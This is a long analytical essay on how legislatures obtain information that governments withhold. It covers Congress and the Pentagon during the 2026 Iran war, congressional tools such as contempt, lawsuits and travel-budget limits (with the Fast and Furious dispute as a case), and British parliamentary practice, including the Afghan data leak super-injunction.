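The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and officials said that Iran had been preparing to strike American bases. The next day, Pentagon officials told Congress that Iran had no plans to strike the bases unless Israel attacked first, according to The New Republic's *Pentagon Destroys Trump's Main Defense on Iran Strikes* (2026). Senators therefore had reason to doubt the official case by 4 March, but they voted 53 to 47 against a resolution to withdraw American forces from the operation unless Congress approved it. Tangle, a news site, noted that only two senators broke with their parties. Daily Times reported that the House has approved a resolution to limit Trump's authority in the war, but the measure also needs the Senate's approval.

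The president may not have had much intelligence to share. Treverton, a former National Security Council member, cites the intelligence director's Senate testimony on 18 March to argue that Trump had sidelined the intelligence agencies in deciding on the war.

On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo intended to "further discourage" visits by legislators and their staff to the area covered by Central Command, the headquarters running the war. He had already restricted the Pentagon's contacts with Congress. *Former Pentagon officials say Hegseth blocking senators from visiting Gulf bases* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the memo's rule that the department would not support any such trip without Hegseth's approval. Members could still fly to the Gulf, but they could not get onto a base.

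The memo was easy to defend that week because two Iranian drones hit the American embassy in Riyadh on the day the government advised Americans to leave the region.

Republicans as well as Democrats soon began to complain about the briefings. On 25 March, with thousands of paratroopers expected to deploy, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, told reporters after a classified briefing that members had asked for the plan and got no answers. He said he did not want operational details, only the options and the reasons for them (Barron, 2026). He accused officials of "tagging the base", meaning that they turned up to brief Congress but said nothing of substance. Roger Wicker, his Republican counterpart in the Senate, said he could see why Rogers might have said that.

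### Damage, costs and warnings

By late April the Pentagon had not publicly described the damage to its Gulf bases, and American officials said it had not described it to Congress either. An official told Israel Hayom (2026) that the department did not discuss damage "for operational security reasons". Much of the damage became public anyway. In an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) in May, The Washington Post compared images published by Iran with other evidence and identified hits on a satellite communications site at Al Udeid, the American air base in Qatar, and on Patriot missile defence equipment in Bahrain and Kuwait.

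Senators also wanted to know how much damage the United States had done to Iran. At a budget hearing in May, Democratic senator Chris Murphy asked General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, whether he disputed press reports that Iran still had as much as 70% of its missiles and drones. Caine and Hegseth both declined to comment on intelligence in an open hearing, according to The Free Press Journal. Murphy asked how, without the assessments, senators could decide whether to keep funding the war.

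Caine and Hegseth had a fair reason not to confirm the figure in public, since doing so would have shown Iran how well American intelligence could count its missiles. A closed session would have avoided that problem. But the administration had been claiming publicly that it had crippled Iran's forces, which makes it hard to justify treating the evidence against that claim as too secret to discuss in public.

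The Pentagon did give Congress cost totals. Hegseth and the acting comptroller, Jules Hurst, presented the first at a House hearing in late April without a detailed breakdown, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Iran War Has Cost $25 Billion So Far, Pentagon Says*. Hurst cautioned in May that the second was not comprehensive, according to *Epic Fury's Epic Cost* (Gordon, 2026). Later figures appear in *War Costs Make Up a Third of the $87.6 Billion Supplemental Request*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, and in Roll Call's *Iran war has cost $38 billion and counting, CBO says* (2026). *Iran war's cost grows to $43.6 billion in new US military estimate* (Finley, 2026) covers the September update, and a Russian news item, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), gives the Pentagon's figure as of November.

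| 2026 | Who gave the figure | Cost so far | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late April | Hegseth and Hurst | $25 billion | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| 12 May | Hurst | $29 billion | Gordon |
| 30 June | Russell Vought, White House budget director | About $30 billion | CSIS |
| July | Hegseth | $37.5 billion | Roll Call |
| September | Pentagon, for costs to 3 September | $43.6 billion | Finley |
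| November | Pentagon | $48 billion | 72news.ru |

Hegseth's total was about $7.5 billion higher than the one Vought had given roughly three weeks earlier. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, estimated that a month of fighting as intense as July's would cost $3 billion, so new fighting can explain less than half of the increase. The two officials were probably counting different things, but without a breakdown legislators could not tell what each had included.

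On 5 March, Brendan Boyle, the senior Democrat on the House Budget Committee, asked the CBO to estimate the costs. Boyle (2026) reminded the CBO that the Pentagon had previously declined to give it data. In May, other Democrats followed up with *Letter to CBO* (Senator Kelly's office, 2026), which cited press reports that the true cost was already $40 billion to $50 billion, including damaged bases and equipment.

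The Pentagon "did not respond" to the CBO's requests for information, so the office worked mostly from public reports. On 15 September it estimated that the fighting had cost $38 billion up to 1 August, very close to Hegseth's own figure. The Pentagon's refusal to help therefore hid little about the cost of the fighting, but it did hide the cost of damage to American bases. Econbrowser's *CBO on Iran War Costs* (2026) quotes the office's statement that it could not estimate the damage, partly because the Pentagon had supplied no values for what Iran had destroyed. That same week, the Pentagon's own inspector general reported that Iran had damaged or destroyed "hundreds" of American buildings and structures in eight countries, but also gave no repair cost.

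The CBO also calculated, from purchases and reported use, that the United States had probably fired between half and two-thirds of its missile defence interceptors since June 2025 and would need at least five years to replace them. Trump and Hegseth had played down the shortage. But in an internal document dated 14 August, the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force and several combatant commanders warned Hegseth of the risks of prolonging the war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon furious over military recommendation leak regarding Iran war*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Military leaders warn Hegseth against extending Iran war operations* (2026) reports that some of them called large-scale operations unsustainable.

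These were much like the doubts that McMaster says the chiefs kept from Congress in 1965, but this time a leak made them public within about two weeks. The Pentagon then reportedly restricted access to that document series. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, did not dispute this when asked. He said in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post that the department does not publicly discuss internal deliberations or who has access to such papers.

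Casualty reporting was also disputed. An Iranian strike on Port Shuaiba in Kuwait killed six Americans in the war's opening days. In July, senators complained that they had still not received the Army's investigation of the strike, according to *Final Letter to DoD re Access to Care after Port Shuaiba Strike* (Senator Warren's office, 2026). The Intercept (2026) reported that the official count left out hundreds of dead and wounded and had once fallen by 15 without explanation. Parnell called a New York Times article about dozens of undisclosed injuries "baseless and malicious". By November, the official toll was 23 dead and more than 850 wounded.

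### The September briefing and the closed base

On 17 September Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave the Senate Armed Services Committee a classified briefing on defence strategy. Senators mostly wanted to discuss Iran. Roll Call's *Pentagon official's 'contemptuous' briefing sparks bipartisan ire* (2026) reports that Colby had no opening statement, which Kevin Cramer, a Republican, found contemptuous. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said that Colby answered yes-or-no questions by promising to reply in writing. Eric Schmitt, another Republican, blamed the Democrats for treating Colby disrespectfully. But a third Republican, Mike Rounds, said he did not think any senator was happy with how much the administration was sharing.

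Colby could not argue, as Caine and Hegseth had in May, that the setting was too public. On the same day, every Senate Democrat except John Fetterman wrote to Hegseth asking for a detailed breakdown of the war's costs by the end of the month.

In early October Murphy travelled to the Gulf and asked to see Al Udeid, which houses about 10,000 troops. He sits on the subcommittee that funds the Pentagon and wanted to see the damage Congress would have to pay for. Military Times' *Pentagon barred Qatar base access to hide Iran war damage* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused, citing the March directive, and that Murphy called this a cover-up. American officers in the region did not brief him either. The State Department helped arrange his trip and set up meetings with diplomats, according to Arab News' *US Senator Murphy says Pentagon denied him access to US base*.

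The Pentagon said it had told Murphy's office before he left. WSHU's *Sen. Murphy claims he was denied access to largest U.S. military base* (2026) reports that Murphy confirmed this but had still hoped for a briefing. The department also said it applied the directive evenly, and it turned away Joni Ernst, a Republican on the Armed Services Committee, around the same time. That counts against the idea that Hegseth was punishing a Democratic critic, but it doesn't address Murphy's complaint that Congress as a whole could not see the damage.

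### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's best argument for secrecy is operational security. Photographs can show Iran that a missile went through a roof, but a damage assessment would also show whether the radar underneath still works. That justifies keeping technical assessments out of open hearings. It is a poor reason for withholding a total repair bill from the CBO, because Iran could learn almost nothing about any particular radar from one dollar figure covering eight countries. Despite the secrecy, the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told The Epoch Times that Iranian strikes "blew the hell out of" the Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain.

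Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy points out that a visiting delegation also needs aircraft, staff and protection that commanders in a war zone may need more. But she also notes that the limits outlasted the main operation, which ended in May, as UA.News' *Pentagon restricts US lawmakers' trips to bases in Persian Gulf* reports. Fighting flared up again in July, but by October the case for turning away one senator who was already in Qatar was much weaker than the case for keeping delegations out had been in March.

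Visits can also help the troops. Evelyn Farkas, a former Senate committee aide and Pentagon official, told Rogelberg about a congressional trip during the Iraq war, when roadside bombs were destroying armoured vehicles. Members of both parties came home and pushed for faster production of vehicles that could better withstand the bombs.

The Pentagon also says it talks to Congress all the time. Central Command counted about 60 meetings, calls and other contacts over the year, according to an investigation by The Atlantic that the Russian newspaper Vedomosti summarizes in *Пентагон ограничил конгрессменам доступ к информации о войне с Ираном*. That is more than one a week, so the military did not cut Congress off. But the count doesn't show how much officials disclosed, and Rogers had complained in March that their briefings left out the substance. Some Republican senators also criticized the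 Pentagon for keeping Democrats out of certain classified briefings.

Congress has responded mainly through its control of spending. In June the Senate's draft defence bill proposed restricting three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over details of the bombing of a girls' school on the war's first day, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls' School Strike* (2026). The attack killed more than 165 people. WOKV reports that senators from both parties backed the provision, and that preliminary findings in March had pointed to outdated intelligence as the likely cause. By November the Pentagon had still not given an official explanation.

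The White House also wants $67.1 billion more for the Pentagon, largely for the war. The CBO found that nearly 37% of that, or about $25 billion, was not directly related to the war. In mid-September the request was stalled in Congress, with no action expected for at least two months. Murphy plans to seek a law guaranteeing members access to overseas bases, but does not expect it to pass before 2027.

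### What the cases can show

Investigators are more likely to study secret decisions that fail than ones that succeed. Legislatures rarely hold hearings about a successful raid, and its files may stay closed because the methods are still in use. Suppose a government makes 100 secret decisions and 30 fail. If committees and historians study 20 of the failures but only 7 of the successes, anyone who reads all 27 studies will think that about three-quarters of secret decisions fail, when the true share is 30%. The bias could be smaller than in this example, because presidents publicize some successes and some failures are presumably still secret.

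These cases therefore can't show how often secrecy leads to bad wars. They also provide little evidence about whether open decisions turn out better, since that would require comparing them with wars that a well-informed legislature debated at length.

The cases are more useful for testing particular excuses. In some, the enemy already knew what the executive was hiding from legislators. North Vietnam knew that B-52s were bombing its bases in Cambodia, and Iran published pictures of the bases it had hit. Germany, however, did not know how far the Manhattan Project had got, as far as historians can tell. Legislators also did not always use the information they received. Most senators did not read the Iraq estimate, and the Pentagon's private briefing on 1 March 2026 does not seem to have changed many votes three days later. Information that arrives after a party has picked its side may affect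 the next vote on funding more than the vote on war.

A fairer sample exists, at least for covert operations. Presidents have had to report these to the intelligence committees for decades, including the successful ones. A historian with access to all the files could compare the results of operations that members questioned closely with the results of those they did not. Most of the files are still classified, so an executive that believes its secrets have served the country well is withholding much of the evidence that could support that belief.

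## What can a legislature do when it is refused, and does it work?

When the executive refuses to give a committee documents or witnesses, Congress can punish the refusal, ask a court to overrule it, hold back something the executive wants, or get the information from someone else. Agencies comply voluntarily more often than not, according to Selin and Moore in *Keeping tabs on the executive*. The times in the table are rough because the two sides can settle at any stage.

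| Instrument | Who can use it | How long it takes | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | A committee, or in many House committees the chair alone | Days to issue, then weeks or months of bargaining | The recipient ignores it |
| Criminal contempt | A majority of either chamber, then a federal prosecutor | Months to a charge, often years to a sentence | The president's Justice Department declines to prosecute |
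| Civil lawsuit | Either chamber, or a committee it authorizes | Usually years | The Congress that sued ends before the case does |
| Detention by Congress | A majority of either chamber | Days, in theory | Members are unwilling to try it |
| Withheld money | Both chambers by law, or either by refusing to pass a spending bill | Often until the next yearly budget | The sum is too small to matter, or too important to hold back |
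| Blocked nomination | A Senate majority, though one senator can cause delay | Weeks or months | The president appoints an acting official |
| Mandatory report | Both chambers, by law | Months or years | The report arrives late or leaves out what matters |
| Government Accountability Office audit | Any committee can require one | Months, sometimes more than a year | The agency withholds records |
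| Inspector general's inquiry | The inspector general, often at Congress's request | Months or years | The president dismisses the inspector general |
| Impeachment | A House majority, then two-thirds of the Senate | Weeks or months | The president's party votes to acquit |

### Contempt and the president's prosecutors

Under a law first passed in 1857, defying a congressional subpoena is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. The House or Senate votes by majority to hold the person in contempt and sends the case to the federal prosecutor for Washington, who works for the attorney general and therefore for the president.

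The law describes taking a contempt case to a grand jury as the prosecutor's duty. But since 1984 the Justice Department has held that it need not prosecute an official who withholds information because the president has claimed executive privilege. This position grew out of a 1982 dispute over hazardous waste, in which the House held Anne Gorsuch, the head of the Environmental Protection Agency, in contempt by 259 votes to 105 and the prosecutor took no action. Administrations of both parties have relied on it. In June 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt for withholding a recording of an interview with President Joe Biden, and the Justice Department declined to prosecute him.

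People who defy Congress are more likely to be prosecuted when the other party controls the Justice Department. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former aides to President Donald Trump, ignored subpoenas from the House committee investigating the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. President Joe Biden's Justice Department prosecuted both, and each served four months in prison in 2024. But the prosecutions produced no information for the committee, which had dissolved in January 2023 without hearing from either man.

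Prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge. An official who defies the House in 2027 could therefore face prosecution under a new president in 2029, unless Trump pardons them first.

Congress can also detain people itself. The Supreme Court's 1927 ruling on the power of inquiry arose after a Senate officer arrested Mally Daugherty, a banker and the brother of a former attorney general, for ignoring a subpoena. The Senate last used its power to detain in the 1930s, against a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers. Detention cannot last beyond the end of the session, and to arrest a serving defense secretary, the House's sergeant-at-arms would have to confront the secretary's armed bodyguards. Some members would rather impose fines. In July 2024 the House voted 210 to 204 against fining Garland $10,000 a day, even though his opponents had the majority.

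### Seven years of Fast and Furious

Federal agents in Arizona hoped to trace guns to Mexican drug cartels, so in 2009 and 2010 they let suspected smugglers buy about 2,000 of them in an operation called Fast and Furious. The agents lost track of most of the guns. In December 2010 investigators found two of them at the scene of the fatal shooting of Brian Terry, a Border Patrol agent. On 4 February 2011 the Justice Department told Congress in a letter that agents had not knowingly let guns go to Mexico. It withdrew the letter that December.

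Darrell Issa, the Republican who chaired the House Oversight Committee, subpoenaed Attorney General Eric Holder in October 2011. The dispute narrowed to papers written after the February letter, which could show when officials realized the letter was wrong and what they decided to tell Congress. On 20 June 2012, President Barack Obama claimed executive privilege over these papers, arguing that they would reveal the Justice Department's deliberations. Eight days later the House voted 255 to 67 to hold Holder in contempt, and the department said it would not prosecute him.

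The House sued in August 2012. The Justice Department argued that courts had no authority to settle such a dispute, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson (not the Judge Jackson of the McGahn case) did not reject that argument until September 2013. In 2014 she gave the department until 3 November to release documents, according to *Operation Fast and Furious Subpoena Fight Settled Between DOJ, House* (2019), a post on the conservative law blog Legal Insurrection. The department then handed over more than 60,000 pages.

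In January 2016 Jackson rejected the privilege claim over many of the remaining papers, largely because the Justice Department had already let its inspector general publish an account of the same deliberations. The department released more documents in April and said it had met its obligations. Jason Chaffetz, who by then chaired the committee, called these only "some of the subpoenaed documents" and said the committee was appealing for the rest (Tucker, *Justice Dept gives Congress documents on Fast and Furious*).

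After taking office in January 2017, the Trump administration had strong political reasons to expose an Obama scandal, yet it still tried to protect the executive's chances of winning future disputes over secrecy. The department and the committee reached a settlement in March 2018, which Attorney General Jeff Sessions presented as a victory for transparency, according to Roll Call's *DOJ agrees to give oversight panel Fast and Furious documents* (2018). But ABA Journal's *Justice Department agrees to turn over Fast and Furious documents* reports that the department would hand over the documents only if the court first erased two of Jackson's rulings on privilege. Jackson refused that October.

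Republicans lost the House in the November 2018 elections. The two sides settled again on 10 April 2019, seven and a half years after the subpoena to Holder, and told the appeals court on 8 May. CNN's *Settlement in Fast and Furious executive privilege lawsuit* (2019) quotes their agreement that neither would treat Jackson's rulings as binding in any other lawsuit. This helped the House in one respect, because Jackson had held that the executive may use the deliberative process privilege against Congress. But it also left the department free to contest the same legal questions again with the next committee.

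A House subpoena lapses when that Congress ends, so a new House must renew both the subpoena and the lawsuit every two years. If the party that sued has a 70% chance of keeping its majority at each election, its chance of keeping it through four elections, the number held during this dispute, is about 24% (0.7⁴). Republicans won the first three and lost the fourth. The lawsuits over Harriet Miers and Donald McGahn also ended in settlements, each under a new president.

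The executive can therefore gain from a case it expects to lose. By the time the committee had most of the Fast and Furious papers, Holder had resigned and Congress could no longer press for his removal. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Fast & Furious Report* quotes an email in which a senior Justice Department official mentions material "that we will eventually need to release to Issa". The official may only have been describing ordinary bargaining, but the email suggests the department expected to release some of what it was withholding.

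### Reports, auditors and inspectors

Congress can avoid asking for the same information repeatedly by requiring a report in law. The executive may then send it late. The defence act for fiscal 2026 had to demand a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine that the previous year's act had already required, according to Army Times' *House passes defense policy bill that pushes boat strike video release* (2025). (The fiscal year runs from October to September.)

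A president can also sign a reporting requirement into law while reserving the right to ignore it. Trump (2025), in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, named 25 provisions that he said would require him to give Congress privileged information. He wrote that his administration would apply them consistently with his constitutional authority to withhold such information, in effect claiming privilege over reports that had not yet been written.

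The Government Accountability Office must investigate a programme if any committee asks, and the law gives it access to agencies' records. But when Vice President Dick Cheney refused to tell the office whom his energy task force had met, its head sued him in 2002 and lost. Judge John Bates held that the office's head had suffered no injury of his own, and noted that neither chamber nor any committee had authorized the suit. Bates later ruled for the House in the Miers case, where the full chamber had voted to sue.

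Inspectors general can often read papers that a committee never sees. The defense secretary may stop the Pentagon's inspector general from pursuing an inquiry that involves operational plans or intelligence, but must tell Congress. The president can also dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump removed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A judge found the dismissals unlawful that September but did not reinstate them. Even so, the Pentagon's inspector general reported in September 2026 on the damage Iran had done to American bases.

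### The defense secretary's travel budget

Congress used its control of funding to seek the videos of the boat strikes. In the first strike, on 2 September 2025, American forces hit a boat off Venezuela, then struck again and killed two survivors. Republicans who watched the footage said the survivors were trying to right the boat and continue their mission, but Democrats found the footage deeply disturbing. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would not commit to releasing the video.

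House and Senate negotiators responded with a clause in the fiscal 2026 defence act. NewsNation's *Frustrated lawmakers hit Hegseth with ultimatum over boat strike videos* quotes the clause, which let Hegseth's office spend "not more than 75 percent" of its travel budget until he complied. He had to give both armed services committees unedited video of the strikes on alleged drug traffickers around Latin America, the orders behind the strikes, and the overdue Ukraine report. Don Bacon, a Republican on the House committee, said, "It's time to show Hegseth we are an independent branch."

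The House passed the act by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it on 18 December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. Two days earlier, Hegseth had announced that members of the two committees would see the full video of the 2 September strike, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth to Share Venezuela Boat Strike Video With More Lawmakers* (2025). The clause may have encouraged this, though Hegseth was already under pressure from both parties. The act required him to give the committees the videos of all the strikes, but he had only arranged for members to watch one.

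Six months later, lawmakers were still asking for the complete video of that strike, Copp and Robertson reported in *Senate targets Hegseth’s travel in standoff over apparent Iran school attack*. They also reported that it was unclear how close Hegseth had come to the spending limit. An office that spreads travel evenly over the year would not use up 75% of its budget until the end of June 2026, nine months into the fiscal year. It could then cut travel for three months until it received a new budget in October. Hegseth also makes fewer foreign trips than earlier defense secretaries, which would make the limit less of a constraint.

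The stricter version that the Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee proposed in June for fiscal 2027 would hold back three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget. At a steady rate of spending, the remaining quarter would last until the end of December. According to Military Times' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing* (2026), the new conditions include investigations of three 2025 strikes in Yemen and an unredacted report on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, besides the boat videos and the inquiry into the bombing of the Iranian girls' school. Copp and Robertson wrote that the House version would hold back 25% again, while Mediaite's *Senators Threaten to Freeze Pete Hegseth’s Travel Budget Over School Bombing Documents*, citing Politico, said it contained no such limit.

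The stricter version is not yet law, partly because of Democrats. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* reports that they blocked the Senate's defence bill in July in protest at the Iran war. The boat strikes continued meanwhile. They had killed at least 87 people when Congress was debating the first travel limit, and *Hegseth calls boat strikes 'lawful' and 'successful' after calls for impeachment* (Roza, 2026) reports at least 240 deaths by November 2026.

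Congress often cuts travel money because it can do so without hurting soldiers, but for the same reason the cut may do little to change a secretary's mind. The 2026 act also limited travel by Pentagon acquisition and research officials until the department set up an office for explosives and propellants that Congress had ordered two years earlier, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Joint Energetics Transition Office Delay Cited In Travel Funds Hold*.

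### Nominations and impeachment

The Senate has more leverage when a president badly wants a nominee confirmed. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan nominated William Rehnquist as chief justice, and the Senate Judiciary Committee asked for memos Rehnquist had written at the Office of Legal Counsel. Reagan claimed executive privilege, but he let senators read some of the memos when several Republicans on the committee seemed ready to join Democrats in voting for a subpoena. The Senate has this leverage only while a relevant nomination is pending, and the House doesn't have it at all.

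The House can impeach an official for the refusal itself. In 1974 its Judiciary Committee approved an article of impeachment against Richard Nixon for defying its subpoenas, and in 2019 the House impeached Trump partly for ordering officials to defy subpoenas in the Ukraine inquiry. An impeachment inquiry also strengthens a committee's legal claim to documents, as George Washington accepted in 1796. But Trump refused to cooperate with the 2019 inquiry, and the Senate acquitted him. Hegseth now faces calls for impeachment over the boat strikes, which he defends as lawful and successful. Removing him would require the votes of 67 senators, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

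### Do investigations hurt presidents?

A committee can damage a president politically even if it never gets the documents. The political scientists Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied how investigations affect presidents' approval ratings in a 2014 article and a 2016 book, *Investigating the President*. The book draws on nearly 13,000 days of congressional hearings into alleged executive misconduct between 1898 and 2014. For the years 1953 to 2006, they estimated that 20 extra days of hearings in a month lowered approval by about 2.5 percentage points, after allowing for other influences such as the economy and war.

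At that rate, one day of hearings lowers the president's approval by an eighth of a point, which is too little for a poll to detect. But several committees can investigate at once, so twenty days of hearings in a month is possible. That would lower a president's approval from 51% to 48.5%, which might worry members of the president's party who face an election soon.

Committees may also investigate more when a president is already in trouble, which could make hearings look more damaging than they are. Kriner and Schickler therefore added a survey experiment, in which the same allegations hurt the president more when respondents read that a congressional investigation had made them. This is good evidence that hearings themselves hurt presidents. How much they do so today is less certain, because opinions of presidents have become more partisan and change less than they did in most of the years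 studied.

Hearings are only part of oversight, however. Selin and Moore counted three kinds of activity by the House Oversight Committee and its Senate counterpart from 1999 to 2021:

| Technique | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that the Government Accountability Office sent the committees | 6,248 | 62% |
| Oversight hearings | 3,061 | 30% |
| Reports by committee members or staff | 744 | 7% |

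Counting only hearings would miss about 70% of these items, including most of the staff investigations, since only 309 of the 744 reports had any connection to a hearing. One report was a single page on the Energy Department's plan to buy $13,000 treadmills and another was 3,592 pages, so the totals are a poor measure of effort. Hearings also serve purposes other than finding things out. One committee staff director told Selin and Moore that "80% of hearings are about the narrative".

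The counts are less informative about strategic decisions. Neither committee specializes in defence or intelligence, and the Government Accountability Office left documents with sensitive information out of the list it gave Selin and Moore.

### Does party control decide?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether Congress investigates more under divided government, when the president's opponents control at least one chamber. David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) found that highly publicized investigations between 1946 and 1990 were about as common under unified government as under divided government. Later studies also counted less publicized investigations. Kriner and Liam Schwartz found in 2008 that divided government brought more and longer investigations, and David Parker and Matthew Dull found a similar pattern in 2009, mainly in the House.

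Selin and Moore found little relationship between divided government and any of their three techniques. Hearings peaked between 2003 and 2006, when Republicans controlled both Congress and the presidency. Both parties worked together on 39% of the committee reports. But the study covers only eleven Congresses, so it could easily miss a moderate effect. It also gives a routine hearing on school meal contracts the same weight as a hostile inquiry into a president.

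These findings are consistent if party control matters most for the inquiries a president least wants to face. Selin and Moore found more minority-party reports under unified government, which supports this explanation. The minority could publish its criticisms but could not make the majority issue a subpoena.

Fisher argued in 2001 that Congress can win most disputes over information "if it has the will", because it has the stronger political weapons. In *The Politics of Executive Privilege* (2004), he adds that persistence matters because presidents promise to cooperate while trying to outlast the inquiry, and agencies send committees large volumes of useless documents. He quotes Antonin Scalia, then head of the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, who told a Senate hearing in 1975 that in an impasse Congress "has means at its disposal to have its will prevail".

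An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks gives a reason to doubt that Congress will use those means. It argues that Republicans in Congress largely gave in to Trump on defence because they feared he would back their primary opponents, and several Republican incumbents did lose that year to candidates he had endorsed. A legislator with that fear may agree that Congress should get the boat videos but still decide that demanding them is not worth risking a seat.

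Fisher's claim is hard to disprove, since one can blame any defeat on a lack of will. House Republicans pursued the Fast and Furious documents through three elections, which looks like a counterexample. But they relied mainly on a lawsuit, and Fisher, who thinks courts should play only a small part in these disputes, would presumably say they should have held up money or nominations instead. The travel limit suggests that party loyalty tends to weaken Congress's demands rather than prevent them. Republicans helped write the limit and then proposed a tougher one, but they chose a penalty that Hegseth could probably tolerate.

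Democrats will have the will and the votes to demand more when they take over Congress in January 2027. They may already have leverage, since the White House's pending request for war funding would traditionally need some Democratic votes in the Senate, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Refusing the money until the Pentagon hands over its damage assessments would hurt the Pentagon far more than a smaller travel budget. But it could also delay replacing the missile interceptors used up in the war, and members who want them replaced may not be willing to wait.

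## Do parliamentary systems get more out of their governments?

When an American president says a document must stay secret, Congress may wait years for anyone independent to rule on the claim. Parliaments have a further problem, because the majority that could overrule a minister usually belongs to the minister's own party or coalition. In Britain, ministers mostly judge their own secrecy claims. In Canada the House of Commons has the final say, at least in principle, and in Germany the Constitutional Court does.

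### Britain: ministers judge, with exceptions

British civil servants testify on behalf of ministers. The government's guidance for them, known as the Osmotherly Rules, dates from 1980, and the latest version is the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014). Under the rules, officials should give committees facts and explain policy but not discuss whether the policy is good. Vize notes in Civil Service World that Parliament has never endorsed the rules, which give ministers the final say on whether a committee may hear a particular official.

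Some officials answer for their own work. The most senior official in each department is personally responsible to the Public Accounts Committee for how the department spends its money. Since 2014, the people running the government's major projects have also answered directly to Parliament for carrying them out (Owusu Tutu, 2014, *SROs to give evidence at Parliamentary Select Committees under updated Osmotherly Rules*). A committee can therefore ask the head of a missile programme why the programme is late, but the official can leave the question of whether Britain needs the missile to the minister.

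A committee cannot force a minister to hand over papers, but the whole House of Commons can order their release through a motion called a humble address. On 13 November 2018, MPs used one to demand the attorney general's full legal advice on the agreement for leaving the European Union. Theresa May's government, which had no majority of its own, did not contest the vote. It then published only a summary, arguing that governments need confidential legal advice. On 4 December the House voted 311 to 293 that ministers were in contempt, and they published the advice the next day. In it, the attorney general warned that trading arrangements for Northern Ireland, which ministers had presented as temporary, could last indefinitely.

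Theresa May's government published its full legal advice on the Brexit deal 22 days after the Commons ordered it to, while the US House of Representatives spent seven and a half years seeking the Justice Department's Fast and Furious papers. But the order worked because May could not win the contempt vote. In September 2019, MPs ordered Boris Johnson's government to hand over advisers' private messages about suspending Parliament. It refused, and the Commons never punished it.

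Secret intelligence goes to a separate body, the Intelligence and Security Committee. The prime minister nominates its nine members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and Parliament appoints them. Ministers can withhold sensitive information from the committee. The prime minister sees its reports before publication and can remove anything he or she judges would harm the agencies' work.

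This also gives the prime minister some control over timing. The committee sent Johnson its report on Russian interference in October 2019, and he did not clear it until after the December election. The new Parliament did not form its own committee until July 2020, when the report came out.

### The leak that MPs could not ask about

Britain ran schemes to resettle Afghans who had worked with its forces. On 22 February 2022 a defence official emailed a spreadsheet of applicants to a trusted contact outside the government, thinking it covered about 150 people. According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), it contained details of about 18,700 applicants and some of their relatives.

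The Ministry of Defence learned of the leak on 14 August 2023, after someone posted the details of ten people on Facebook. Journalists also knew, and the ministry feared that their reports would lead the Taliban to hunt for the list, so it asked the High Court to stop them from reporting the leak. Bancroft reports in *Secret gagging order should not have been used* that Ben Wallace, then the outgoing defence secretary, later told MPs he had wanted only a temporary order. On 1 September a judge went further than the ministry had asked and granted a super-injunction, which made it unlawful to reveal even that the order existed.

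In *Secretary of State for Defence v Persons Unknown*, a judgment written in November 2023 but kept secret until 2025, Chamberlain (2025) explained that the order did not restrict what anyone said in Parliament. No court could lawfully impose such a restriction. But "MPs and peers cannot ask questions about something they do not know about", and ministers decided not to tell them.

John Healey, Labour's defence spokesman, was the only person in opposition who learned of the leak. Healey told the Commons that a minister briefed him on 12 December 2023 and served him with the super-injunction at the start of the meeting (Hansard, 2025). Luke Pollard, who spoke for Labour on the Afghan schemes, had been raising worries about their handling of data. He learned of the super-injunction only when he became a minister, according to a transcript published by UK Parliament.

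Meanwhile, ministers created a secret resettlement scheme for people on the list who were in the most danger and did not qualify for existing schemes. In November 2023 they planned to bring about 150 people and their immediate families to Britain, and in March 2024 they added about 2,300 more people and 11,500 relatives.

The ministry also kept the leak from the people who check its spending. It told one director at the National Audit Office about a secret matter involving a data breach, but gave no details of its scale or cost and barred the director from telling colleagues, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghan data breach*. The Independent's *Intelligence committee demands to know why ministers kept them in the dark* reports that the Intelligence and Security Committee wasn't told either. The data regulator knew but opened no formal investigation. Its officers kept no notes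 of that decision because, they said, the material was too secret to write down, according to The Independent's *Afghan data breach was 'wake-up call' for government's data security*.

Chamberlain had warned of a "scrutiny vacuum" in November 2023, and in May 2024 he ordered an end to the secrecy. The High Court's *Ministry of Defence -v- Global Media and Entertainment Ltd and others* (2025) sets out his reasons. The government was by then planning to relocate about 20,000 people at a cost of several billion pounds, which is normally a matter for political debate. He thought the secrecy order was probably protecting those people but harming the larger number whom Britain did not plan to move, because they could not take precautions against a danger they had not heard about.

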